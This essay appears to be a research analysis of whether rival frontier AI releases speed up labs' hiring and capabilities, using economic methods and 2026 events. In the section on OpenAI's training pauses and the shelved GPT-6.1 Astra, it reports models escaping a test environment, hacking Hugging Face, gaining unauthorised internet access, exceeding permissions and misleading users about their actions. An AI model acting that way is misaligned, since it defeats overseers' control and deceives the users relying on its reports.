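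Of the people who left DeepMind over the 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. So about 60% of the departures did not change the industry's total headcount, and the remaining 40% went to start-ups, other companies or elsewhere. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic could not all have grown so quickly by hiring from one another, so they must have brought in many people from outside the leading companies. Zeki's figures don't show how many of those people would have joined without any particular release. Current and former DeepMind staff gave Nolan several reasons for the departures, including large cash offers and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Only one of the reasons, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, has much to do with rivals' models.

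Counts of individual moves based on press reports differ widely. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* lists 50 moves between leading labs from January 2025 to August 2026, while its *21 documented moves between frontier AI labs since 2025* lists 21 over almost the same period. Both were compiled automatically from news stories, which are more likely to cover famous researchers. Goldman wrote in December 2025 that dozens of top OpenAI researchers had left for Meta and the start-up Thinking Machines alone.

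Studies of the wider economy have far larger samples. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) uses 109,045 job changes into US public companies between 2010 and 2023 to study how hiring AI staff affects productivity. Li and colleagues found that the top tenth of companies received 73% of AI hires from other firms in 2022, up from 56% in 2010. Neither study examines what companies did after a rival's release.

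### Designing a staffing event study

Li and colleagues provide a template. They looked for companies that suddenly became more central in the network of AI job changes, and matched each one with a similar company in the same industry that never did. They compared the pairs from three years before the change to five years after. The companies that became more central were worth about 10% more afterwards than their matches.

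A study of frontier releases would need monthly data. The unit could be a group of roles at one company in one month, and the outcome $y$ the logarithm of the number of people who start in those roles. Hires from rivals and newcomers would need separate regressions, because only newcomers add to the industry's total. The equation might be

$$y_{cgt} = a_{cg} + b_{ct} + \sum_{k=-3}^{12} \theta_k\, R_{c,t-k}\, F_g + \varepsilon_{cgt}.$$

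Here $a_{cg}$ is company $c$'s normal hiring for role group $g$, and $b_{ct}$ captures anything that changes all its hiring in month $t$, such as a new round of funding. $R_{c,t-k}$ is the number of flagship models that rivals released $k$ months earlier. $F_g$ equals 1 for frontier development and 0 for comparison roles such as sales. Each $\theta_k$ measures how much frontier hiring rises relative to the comparison roles $k$ months after a rival's release. If $\theta_k$ is positive for negative $k$, meaning before the release, either the company anticipated the release or something else drove both the hiring and the release.

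The comparison group is the weak point, because transfers out of it distort the result. If the outcome is headcount and a company moves 50 people from advertising to frontier models, the gap between the two groups widens by 100, even though frontier models gained only 50 people.

Comparing companies doesn't separate responses to a release from common causes such as an investment boom, because all of them see the release on the same day. Adding a term to the regression for each role group in each month, shared by all companies, would remove those common causes. But the number of rivals' releases is the industry's total minus the company's own, and the term would absorb the total, so the regression would measure how a company's hiring follows its own launches. Without the term, a boom that raises both hiring and launches would look like a response to rivals' releases.

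Hiring also takes months. After a release, managers have to agree on a budget, find candidates and make offers. Recruits then have to leave their old jobs, and some update their profiles long after they start. Four months from decision to start date is a reasonable guess for an ordinary hire, but hiring a DeepMind researcher with a 12-month noncompete clause would take more than a year. At the 2023 pace of one flagship launch every 38 days, about three launches fell within four months. At the 2026 pace of one every eight days, about 15 fall within four months and about 46 within 12 months.

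Suppose each rival release leads a company to hire 60 extra researchers, who start at an even rate over the next ten months. At the 2026 pace of releases, the effects of 38 releases would overlap at any time. The company's hiring would be high every month and would not rise after any particular release, much like hiring at a company that was growing for other reasons.

Even a sharp burst of hiring is hard to trace to a release. Of the 50 moves in Keenable's longer list, 26 took place in June and July 2025, as Meta assembled its superintelligence unit. If companies take five months to respond, this hiring could be a response to DeepSeek R1, released in January, but if they take two or three months, it could be a response to OpenAI's o3 or to Meta's own disappointing spring.

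Reassignment is much faster than hiring, since a manager can move someone within days, so it should be easier to link to a single release. But records of who worked on which project each week exist only inside the companies. Those records would show how many people worked on a project, not what they discovered, and a researcher may add very little to a project that doesn't have enough computing power.

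## Whether rivals' capabilities also moved

Of the outcomes outsiders can measure, test scores come closest to showing whether development sped up. They measure what a model can do, regardless of its price or how many people worked on it. But they reflect a company's response to a rival's launch only after a long delay. OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after training ended, and it had settled on the data and methods before that. If a rival's launch in January leads a company to redesign its next model, which takes four months to train and two to test, any gain in capability appears in July. At the 2026 pace, companies will have launched more than 20 other flagship models by then.

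Public scores also may not show a speed-up that is already happening. METR, a research group that tests AI models, assessed Anthropic in October 2026 and estimated that the pace of progress there had about doubled, according to Globaia. METR's estimate was higher than Anthropic's own, mainly because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

### Catching up on a leaderboard

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) tests whether developers improve most where they trail their rivals. It uses data from LM Arena, a website that rates models by having people vote for the better of two models' answers. A 100-point lead means that people prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time. The data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. Only eight of LM Arena's 28 categories, including coding,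 maths and creative writing, go back to 2024, so the analysis uses those.

Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leading model and the 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, and the gap between the leader and the 50th fell by 66%. Part of this narrowing could come from the growing number of models, which puts more of them near the top. But the number of developers within 100 points of the leader also rose 2.4-fold.

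Developers kept some of their own strengths and weaknesses as they converged. In 29 of 104 developer-category pairs, the developer was better than its overall level would predict in every quarter, or worse in every quarter. Anthropic was persistently weaker in English, for example, and Cohere stronger in creative writing. Raman and colleagues also found that two developers' profiles were on average no more alike than if the scores had been shuffled. That doesn't rule out imitation, because they first subtracted each category's average, which removes any strength that all developers share.

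The catch-up test covers 106 occasions on which one of 12 developers got a new top-rated model. For developer $i$, category $k$ and quarter $t$, the regression is

$$\Delta\theta_{ikt} = \eta_{ik} + \gamma_{kt} + \beta\, g_{ikt} + \varepsilon_{ikt}.$$

$\Delta\theta$ is how much higher the new model's rating is than the old one's, and $g$ is how far the old model trailed the best rival. $\eta_{ik}$ controls for each developer's usual improvement in a category, and $\gamma_{kt}$ controls for anything that raised all developers' scores in that category in that quarter. The estimate of $\beta$ is 0.48 (standard error 0.117), so a developer that trailed by 10 more points improved by 4.8 more points.

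This pattern could arise without any response to rivals, because the old model's rating is used to calculate both the gap and the next improvement. If that rating is too low by chance, both will look too big. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually low or high result to be followed by a more ordinary one.

Raman and colleagues tested how much of the effect could come from random error in the votes. They split 116,257 votes in half at random, calculated ratings from each half, and treated the two sets of ratings as if they came from an old and a new model. The regression gave a slope of 0.099 even though nothing had improved. That is about a fifth of the actual estimate, so random error in the votes can't explain most of the effect.

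However, regression to the mean doesn't require errors in the votes. A developer might make a poor training choice that really does weaken one model's coding, and then do as well as usual next time. The term $\eta_{ik}$ adds to the problem because it in effect compares each rating with the developer's own average, which includes its later models. With only about nine releases per developer, a rating below that average tends to precede higher ones by construction. If ratings moved in random steps, with no catching up, the expected slope for $T$ releases would be $3/(T+1)$, or about 0.3. The estimate is about one and a half standard errors above that.

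A further regression separates the developer's old rating from the best rival's. If developers close a fraction $\beta$ of the gap, then

$$\theta^{\text{new}} = (1-\beta)\,\theta^{\text{old}} + \beta\,\theta^{\text{rival}},$$

so the coefficient on the rival's rating should be about 0.48. Raman and colleagues estimate −0.078, with a 95% interval from about −0.31 to 0.15. A weak old model predicts a large improvement, but a strong rival doesn't. This is the most informative result in the study for anyone interested in rival responses, and it points away from them.

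The study doesn't settle whether developers improve their models in response to rivals, because it measures the rival's rating just before the new model comes out, when the developer has already finished training it. A fairer test would use the rival's rating from six or nine months earlier. The regression also controls for anything that affects all categories in a quarter, so it would miss a company that responded to a rival by working harder on everything.

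Techniques that spread from one developer to another can produce catch-up too. Suppose a leader gains 60 points in maths from a new training method, and a competitor adopts the method two quarters later and gains the same 60. The competitor's improvement equals its gap, so the regression estimates complete catch-up. The term $\gamma_{kt}$ removes the method's effect only if all developers benefit in the same quarter. If the competitor learned the method from published research, it wasn't responding to the leader's release.

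Raman and colleagues don't claim to have shown that competition causes the convergence. Their figures describe distances between models, so they can't show whether the leading model is improving faster.

### A break in the trend

Epoch AI's capabilities index combines results from nearly 40 benchmarks and does track the leading model. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rises almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The analysis is a form of interrupted time series, in which a researcher fits a trend before and after some date and looks for a change:

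$$E_t = a + b\,t + c\,\max(0,\ t - t^*) + \varepsilon_t.$$

$E_t$ is the record score at time $t$, $b$ is its yearly growth before the break $t^*$, and $b + c$ is its yearly growth afterwards. Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible break dates and chose the one that fitted best, 8 April 2024. Growth was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after, an increase of 85% (rounded to 90% in the summary).

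The fit uses only the 17 models that set a record between December 2021 and December 2025, six of which came before the break. Three of those six date from December 2021 and January 2022, when few benchmarks existed, and their scores are very uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. A line with a break did better than a straight one in about 80 to 90% of resampled datasets, depending on the criterion.

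The early trend is also uneven. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and the next model to set a record, Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, scored only 0.8 points higher. Some of the later acceleration may reflect the end of that pause.

The index also has no natural unit. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares it to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same size as the step from 115 to 130. If the scale stretches the upper range, steady progress will look like acceleration. Growth in METR's measure of the length of tasks that models can complete also sped up by 40% from October 2024, but the post suggests that both measures could be distorted in the same way.

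Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) addresses some of these concerns by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures and comparing how well each curve predicted later results. It also filled in the days between records, so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress. Progress accelerated on three measures. The fourth, WeirdML, allows models only five attempts at an unusual machine-learning task. It showed no acceleration, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

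### Which event gets the credit

The 90% interval for the date of the break runs from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024. That period includes many releases, so the estimated date doesn't tie the break to a particular one.

| Candidate | Date | Position relative to the interval | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT sets off a race | November 2022 | Fits if the effect took 4 to 21 months | So do most other events of 2022 and 2023 |
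| Anthropic takes the record with Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | Inside | Rivals had little time to respond by April |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | Inside | It scored lower than the 14-month-old GPT-4 |
| First reasoning model, o1-preview | September 2024 | 24 days after the end | The cause would come after the effect |
| More computing power | No single date | Can't be placed | GPT-5's training used only about three times as much as GPT-4's |

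Reasoning models are the most popular explanation for the acceleration, even though the first one came out after the interval ends. Epoch AI's fit requires the two lines to meet, which may explain the mismatch. If scores actually jumped when reasoning models arrived, a fit that doesn't allow a jump would place the change in slope too early. The later report found both a jump and a trend two to three times as steep for reasoning models, and separate lines for reasoning and other models fitted best on the three accelerating measures.

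The cause is still unclear, because several things changed within a few months. Epoch AI lists greater use of computing power when models answer questions, heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), and models that write out their reasoning. Computing power for training is a weaker explanation. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, xAI used about 24 times as much to train Grok 4 as OpenAI did for GPT-4, yet Grok 4 scored below GPT-5. But these estimates leave out the computing power that companies also need for experiments.

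The statistical obstacle is simple. With a separate term for each candidate $j$, the model becomes

$$E_t = a + b\,t + \sum_j c_j \max(0,\ t - t_j) + \varepsilon_t.$$

If the dates $t_j$ are close together, the data determine only the sum of the $c_j$, which is about 7.1 points a year. A line that attributes all 7.1 points to reasoning models and one that attributes five of them to new competitors will fit the 17 records almost equally well. To separate the candidate causes, researchers would need a series that only one of them affected, because more precise scores wouldn't help.

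The acceleration may also not have started with a particular event. Epoch AI found that several smoothly accelerating curves fitted each measure nearly as well as a trend with a break, and a smooth curve has no break date to compare with a release date.

The measures that accelerated are concentrated in programming and maths, where software can check answers automatically, which makes reinforcement learning easier. WeirdML, which hasn't been a focus of that training, is the nearest thing to a comparison series. If it really didn't accelerate, a new technique explains the pattern better than a general increase in effort does. Competition could still be involved, since companies compete hardest to sell programming tools.

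Future data may help to separate the explanations. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that progress will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of spending on computing power and can no longer grow so quickly. There is less reason to expect a slowdown if a lasting increase in competition caused the faster progress.

Epoch AI's more recent estimate, with data to September 2026, is that the capabilities index has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. Over the same two years, flagship launches became more than three times as frequent, but growth on the index did not speed up to match. This suggests that most of the extra launches were smaller improvements along much the same trend.

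### Drug research

Economists have tested for races in older industries, which have far better records. *Racing To Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) studied drug discovery. Economic theory often treats it as a race in which the first company to patent a molecule takes everything, so each company has to spend more whenever a rival does.

Ten companies, five American and five European, gave Cockburn and his fellow economists confidential figures for their spending on individual research programmes, such as work on one class of heart drug, over about two decades. Together the companies accounted for roughly a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research spending, according to Cockburn in *Racing to Invest – Patent Races in Pharmaceutical Research?*, a chapter in a 1999 collection from the Office of Health Economics in London.

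Cockburn compares the theory to a gold rush, where everyone arrives at once when somebody finds gold, and each nugget one digger finds leaves fewer for the others. If the theory is right, companies' spending should rise together, and a rival's success should make a company's own research less productive.

The economists also had to deal with common causes, since a scientific discovery can make every company invest in the same field. They tracked the 100 most cited life-science papers each year and treated them as the "starter's gun" of a race. In simplified form, the spending regression was

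$$x_{ipt} = \rho\, x_{ip,t-1} + \phi\, \bar{x}_{-i,pt} + \lambda\, z_{pt} + \varepsilon_{ipt},$$

where $x_{ipt}$ is company $i$'s spending on programme $p$ in year $t$, $\bar{x}_{-i,pt}$ is its rivals' spending on the same kind of programme, and $z_{pt}$ covers scientific discoveries and demand. Racing would make $\phi$ clearly positive.

Cockburn and Henderson found that a company's spending in one year almost perfectly predicted its spending in the next. They found only a very weak correlation between a company's spending and its rivals', which disappeared once they accounted for scientific opportunity. They also compared yearly changes in spending, which should reveal sudden responses, and found no link.

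The gold-rush prediction about success also failed. Cockburn and Henderson measured success as important patents per research dollar. According to OHE's collection, a company whose rivals were 10% more productive than average was itself about 2% more productive. The economists interpreted this as companies learning from one another. If the same holds for AI, a strong release could speed up rivals by showing them what works, even if they don't spend more in response.

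The study doesn't show that drug companies ignored their rivals. Cockburn gives the example of a runner who starts 20 metres behind an equally fast opponent and gives up, because the leader can always respond. A race like that also produces little correlation in effort. The study covers only discovery, the stage before clinical trials, and companies may compete differently later. Drug companies fund programmes steadily for three to five years, whereas Altman reorganised parts of OpenAI within two weeks of Gemini 3's release.

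### Disk drives

Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, asked how a company's distance from the leader affects its decision to innovate. He chose computer disk drive makers because their industry is unusually well suited to detecting races. Companies that trailed the leader innovated more, even after he controlled for technological opportunity, limits on financing, and companies entering and leaving the industry.

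His best evidence is a comparison within the industry. The pattern was weaker where rivalry matters less, for example among companies that make drives mainly for their own computers. Rivalry would explain this difference, but regression to the mean would have no obvious reason to be weaker among those companies.

The result has another possible explanation. Igami, an economist at Yale, modeled disk-drive makers between 1981 and 1998 and found that established companies were slow to innovate because a new product would take sales from their old one. This explained at least 51% of their delay relative to new entrants. In that case, the gap between leaders and followers comes partly from leaders holding back, even if followers don't speed up. An AI company whose current flagship sells well might likewise see less reason to replace it.

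### What it would take to repeat them for AI

Lerner's design is the easier one to copy. A researcher could use Epoch AI's scores to record, for each company and quarter, how far it trailed the leader and whether it then improved its best model. Five frontier companies over four years would give about 80 observations, and neighbouring quarters wouldn't be independent. Lerner's comparison also has an equivalent, since some companies earn money by selling access to models while others, such as Meta, have mainly used them in their own products. Lags would remain a problem because a company's position should affect the model it begins next, which may come out two or three quarters later.

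Copying the drug study would come much closer to measuring a development speed-up, but it needs records that companies keep to themselves.

| Drug study | Equivalent for AI | What outsiders have |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending on each research programme | Computing power and staff for each model in development, week by week | Company-wide totals |
| Important patents | Scores of every trained model, with the date training finished | Scores of released models, with launch dates |
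| Most cited scientific papers | Published techniques and chip deliveries | Papers, and some chip data |
| Sales in each class of drug | Revenue from each product | Scattered reports |

With weekly records, a researcher could check whether a company moved computing power to its next model in the weeks after a rival's release, and whether that model then reached a given score sooner than planned. Several companies would have to take part, because one company's records can't show whether its rivals reacted to the same release or whether all of them were responding to a new paper.

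METR's work at Anthropic suggests that a company will sometimes let outsiders see unreleased models. Records of computing power are more sensitive. According to Globaia, METR's assessment was going to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part before METR reached any conclusions.

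## Estimating what a company's absence would change

Researchers with full internal records could see how companies responded to particular releases. But the dispute over Anthropic is about what would have happened without the company, and they couldn't work that out by adding up the effects of its releases. Rivals may respond to a company before it releases anything, as OpenAI may have done when it heard rumours of Claude in 2022. Other responses would have happened without Anthropic, because at the 2026 pace of releases another company would have launched a flagship model a week or so later and given OpenAI the same reason to hurry.

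Without Anthropic, its staff, money and ideas would also have gone somewhere. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, founded the company with colleagues who left OpenAI when he did. They might otherwise have stayed there, joined Google or left the field. Anthropic's investors would have had billions of dollars to put into other companies, which could have bought some of the same chips.

The size of this effect depends on how much of the effort would have ended up at other frontier companies. Suppose a company accounts for a share $s$ of all the work on frontier models, and a fraction $r$ of that work would have gone on at its rivals if the company hadn't existed. Suppose also that quadrupling the work doubles the pace of progress, as Gan assumes for research computing. Without the company, a year's progress would take longer by a factor of

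$$\bigl(1 - s(1-r)\bigr)^{-1/2}.$$

For an invented company with a quarter of the work ($s = 0.25$), the formula gives:

| Share of its work that would have moved to rivals | Fall in total work | Extra time for a year's progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 days |
| 80% | 5% | 9 days |
| 50% | 12.5% | 25 days |
| 0% | 25% | 56 days |

Nobody knows which row applies to Anthropic. The formula also leaves out competitive pressure, which most of the argument is about. It doesn't account for duplicated work either. If two companies spend months separately solving the same training problem, merging them loses less progress than the headcount suggests. A researcher might also have had a good idea at Anthropic that she would never have had at Google.

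### Interruptions in 2026

Nobody can remove a company to see what happens, so economists look for natural experiments, in which an outside event removes one thing and leaves the rest roughly as it was. Several frontier models and training runs stopped for a while in 2026. If Anthropic's best model makes its rivals hurry, they should hurry less while that model is off the market.

Without Anthropic, rivals might also hurry more, because its customers would be looking for a replacement. So a researcher can't say in advance which change in rivals' conduct would be evidence of competitive pressure.

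| Interruption | Dates | What stopped | Rivals' launches during it or soon after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 suspended | 12 June to 1 July | Access to Anthropic's best model | GPT-5.6 Sol, limited preview on 26 June with the public release postponed; Grok 4.5 and Kimi K3 in July |
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Some reinforcement learning | Claude Fable 5.1, early September |
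| OpenAI's September pause | Late September to 1 October | Training of its most capable models | Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September; Sonnet 5.5, 28 September; Haiku 5.5, 7 October |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Planned for October; successor on 17 November | One release | Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November; Gemini 4 Carbon, by mid-November |

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government applied export controls to it after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the controls barred foreign nationals from using the model, and the company cut off everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Bove (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed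 this. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

OpenAI unveiled GPT-5.6 on 26 June, during the suspension, but only about 20 partners could use its best version, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*.

OpenAI limited its most advanced models because the US government asked it to, not because Fable 5 was absent. The Indian Express' *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna* described OpenAI as the second frontier company, after Anthropic, to do so at the government's request, and OpenAI complained publicly about the arrangement. Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary government reviews of frontier models, lasting up to 30 days before release. Washington's new interest in frontier models was therefore a common cause of both companies' restrictions.

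OpenAI was also well advanced with GPT-5.6 before Fable 5 went offline. Telegraph India's *Sol searching* reported that OpenAI had spent multiple weeks looking for weaknesses in the model and had used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated attacks. The preview came 14 days after the suspension began, so at least some of that testing probably came before it.

The suspension didn't take away much of what Anthropic offered, either. Customers had used Fable 5 for only three days and could go back to Claude Opus 4.8. On 30 June, Anthropic also launched a mid-range model, which *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) describes as close to Opus 4.8 at a lower price. The suspension also ended gradually. Some US organisations got back Mythos 5, Fable 5's less restricted twin, after the government approved it on 26 June, and subscribers had a cap on their use of Fable 5 until 7 July.

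Even a perfect 18-day absence would be too short to show a statistically significant drop in rival launches. By Segreto's figures for 2026, companies other than Anthropic launched a flagship about every 11 days, so 1.6 launches would be expected in 18 days. If launches were independent, there would be a 20% chance of none even if no company changed its behaviour. The absence would have to last about 33 days, with no rival launches, for the result to be significant at the 5% level.

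### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI's pauses tell us more about development speed, because they interrupted research instead of sales. In July, its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for some kinds of work, then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold, but other research and product work had continued throughout, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September.

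Rivals learned about the pause on 18 August, after OpenAI had resumed smaller-scale training. Unless somebody told them earlier, they couldn't have responded during most of the pause.

In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported the company's 23 October announcement that training had resumed on 1 October. Rivals may therefore have believed that the pause lasted three weeks longer than it did. A study of their responses needs the length of the pause as they perceived it, which can only be guessed.

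Soha's *Tin cực vui cho người dùng Claude* dates the launch of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to 22 September, about when the pause began, Sonnet 5.5 to 28 September and Haiku 5.5 to 7 October. Anthropic can't have trained and tested any of them in the few days after OpenAI's trouble started. It could have brought the launches forward, but releasing three sizes of one model family in 15 days looks more like a planned sequence. CNA's *Anthropic launches third Claude 5.5 model, expanding AI lineup before planned IPO* mentions that Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public.

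Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI and other frontier companies faced more scrutiny because their models had escaped safeguards during testing. If Anthropic or Google tightened their own security that summer, their research may have slowed for the same reason as OpenAI's. A researcher would then see rivals slow down while OpenAI was paused, which is also what would happen if the pause had eased competitive pressure on them.

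Any effect on capabilities would take about six months to appear, and by then more than 20 other flagship launches would have given rivals reasons to change their plans again.

### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had cancelled the launch over safety problems. In tests, the model exceeded its permissions and was more likely to mislead users about what it had done. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) added that OpenAI could use the base of the model for further training, so cancelling the launch did not waste the research.

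The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, 17 to 47 days later than OpenAI had planned, depending on the intended date in October. In the meantime, two rivals overtook the best model OpenAI was selling. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives Artificial Analysis index scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra, 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon and about 57 for the old GPT-6 Astra.

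Neither rival seems to have slowed down during the gap, but Anthropic had a strong reason of its own to launch when it did. Anthropic's *Announcements* lists Fable 5.2 on 9 November and the start of the investor roadshow for its share sale on 10 November, so Anthropic would probably have wanted a new flagship that week whatever OpenAI was doing.

Amodei's call in September for the industry to slow down may have had the opposite effect. Infostart's *Még egy nagyot gurított az Anthropic a tőzsdei megmérettetése előtt* (2026) noted that Fable 5.2 was Anthropic's first launch at this level since that call. If his argument led Anthropic to wait a few weeks, it did so while OpenAI's new flagship was missing.

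The clearest sign of a reaction came from OpenAI when it returned. Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than its predecessor. Eight days later OpenAI charged the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, also a 20% cut. OpenAI may have been responding to Anthropic or to Gemini 4 Carbon, which had launched at a lower price than GPT-6 Astra, or its own costs may have fallen.

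OpenAI was not really absent in these weeks, because it had launched the smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna in September and was selling GPT-6.1 Sol before GPT-6.2 came out. A cleaner natural experiment would need one company's research to stop for at least six months for a reason that didn't affect the others, such as a fire at its main data centre. Even that would measure only the effect of an absence that everyone expected to be temporary.

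### Amodei's account of 2022

In February 2026 Amodei said on the investor Nikhil Kamath's podcast that Anthropic had an early Claude before ChatGPT came out, but chose to keep it off the market for fear of starting an arms race. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes him as saying that "probably the world gained a few months". He called the decision very expensive commercially, since Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI. He said that once ChatGPT had started the race, Anthropic no longer had that reason to wait.

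His critics reply that OpenAI heard about Claude anyway and rushed out ChatGPT to be first. One commenter on an online forum about AI safety put a probability of about 30% on OpenAI having built ChatGPT largely because somebody there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. Another thought Anthropic still deserved credit, arguing that a model rivals hear about speeds up the industry more than one kept completely secret, but less than a heavily publicized launch.

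Both sides could be right because they compare what happened with different things. The first date in this table is invented, since Amodei didn't say when Claude was ready.

| World | When the chatbot race starts |
|---|---|
| Anthropic releases its early Claude | August 2022 |
| What happened | 30 November 2022 |
| Anthropic never exists, and OpenAI keeps its original plan | Early 2023 |

The world had nearly four months more time than in the first row because Anthropic held back, but one to four months less than in the last row because Anthropic existed. Amodei's claim also requires that a Claude launch in 2022 would have caused as much excitement as ChatGPT did. It might not have, because Anthropic was little known at the time.

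### The guess of three to five months

In 2023 another commenter on the forum guessed that over nine months Anthropic's existence had brought forward the arrival of advanced AI by three to five months and led to two significant product features that would not otherwise have existed. The commenter reasoned that OpenAI had almost no other competitor at its level. Google hadn't yet launched anything comparable, so without Anthropic, OpenAI could have stayed at the level of ChatGPT for longer and then sold GPT-4 without add-ons such as plugins. Anthropic had also just increased the amount of text Claude could read at once to 100,000 tokens, and the commenter thought OpenAI would feel it had to respond.

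Most of the three to five months came from the assumption that OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 early. The person arguing with the commenter thought it was a big leap to assume that releasing a product some months early would make transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) arrive that many months early. Research would have continued if ChatGPT had been delayed. The companies already working on such models had plenty of money and could work at nearly full speed between ChatGPT and GPT-4, and GPT-4 would have been just as impressive when it came out. Politicians would also have started paying attention later, so the delay might have delayed regulation too.

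The commenter answered that the effects compound, because an earlier launch brings forward investment, hiring and chip orders, and AI itself helps with AI research. On this view, the months saved on the product were if anything a lower bound on the total time saved.

How much ChatGPT's release date mattered depends on what investors respond to. If they put money into AI because ChatGPT excited them, and the only limit after that was the time needed to hire people and build data centres, then an earlier ChatGPT would have brought forward everything that followed. If they respond to the quality of the best visible model, ChatGPT's date hardly matters as long as GPT-4's date stays the same. The sceptic guessed that the truth was somewhere in between.

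The sceptic had been more worried about such effects in mid-2022 and thought each further release mattered less once the race was under way. On that view, the 2023 guess is weak evidence of Anthropic's effect in 2026, when OpenAI also has to worry about Google, xAI and several Chinese companies.

### The debate over Claude 3

The same disagreement came back when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024. One defender of the release argued that if OpenAI launched its next model three months early, the time would probably come from safety testing and product development. OpenAI would need something better than Claude 3, so it was unlikely to cut the main training run or the later fine-tuning. The defender admitted that shorter testing was possible and might set a bad precedent for more dangerous models, but thought it unlikely that Claude 3 would change OpenAI's launch dates at all. OpenAI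 had released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, "Pi Day", which suggested that it wasn't trying to launch as early as possible.

Someone replied on the forum that people now thought Claude was better than ChatGPT and that Altman wouldn't let this last. The defender answered that if OpenAI had GPT-4 ready in February and waited until Pi Day for fun, its researchers would still have spent those weeks working on the next model, so launching in February wouldn't have brought that model any closer.

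The defender did see one way Claude 3 might speed up research. Its scores showed what was possible, and rivals could sometimes guess from them how Anthropic had done it. But Google had already published strong results for Gemini Ultra, and OpenAI had had a year since GPT-4 to find the same tricks. The defender estimated that Claude 3 shortened timelines by three months at worst, the bottom of the other commenter's range.

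GPT-5 came out in August 2025, 17 months after Claude 3. This is some evidence against a dramatic rush, though nobody outside OpenAI knows when GPT-5 would have come out otherwise.

### A bound on the carry-over

The 2023 argument and the Claude 3 argument both depend on a quantity that one can call the carry-over: the share of a launch shift that reappears as an earlier completion of the next model. In the Pi Day example it is zero. The commenter who guessed three to five months thought it was at least 100%. If a company responds to its rivals $n$ times a year, each time launching $d$ days early, and a share $k$ carries over, then the total speed-up per year is

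$$S = n \times d \times k.$$

Suppose there are six responses a year of 14 days each. These numbers are illustrative and probably high. Six is more than half of OpenAI's flagship launches in a year at its 2026 pace of about ten, and 14 days is at the top of the plausible range for GPT-5.2. The last column assumes that other rivals' launches would have prompted four of the six responses anyway. This correction is needed to estimate the effect of one company's existence from the effect of its releases.

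| Carry-over | Speed-up per year | If four of the six would have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 days | 0 days |
| 25% | 21 days | 7 days |
| 100% | 84 days | 28 days |

The carry-over matters more than anything else in this calculation, since it can move the answer from zero to nearly three months a year. It also affects how plausible the 2023 guess of three to five months is. If those months came from two early launches, ChatGPT and GPT-4, full carry-over would mean each launch came 45 to 75 days early, which is believable. With a carry-over of 25%, each would have had to come six to ten months early, which means OpenAI would otherwise have kept GPT-4 to itself for more than a year after training it.

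The table bounds only the speed-ups that come from launch shifts, and only if the carry-over is between 0 and 100%. The carry-over would be above 100% if investment compounds in the way the commenter described, and negative if serving customers earlier takes chips away from research.

### Why existing methods don't measure it

Launch dates come closest to showing what a company's absence would change, because the gap after an early launch should depend on how much of the shift carries over to the next one. If a launch comes $d$ days early and a fraction $k$ of that shift carries over, the gap should lengthen by $d(1-k)$ days. For a 14-day shift, that is 14 days if nothing carries over and zero if everything does.

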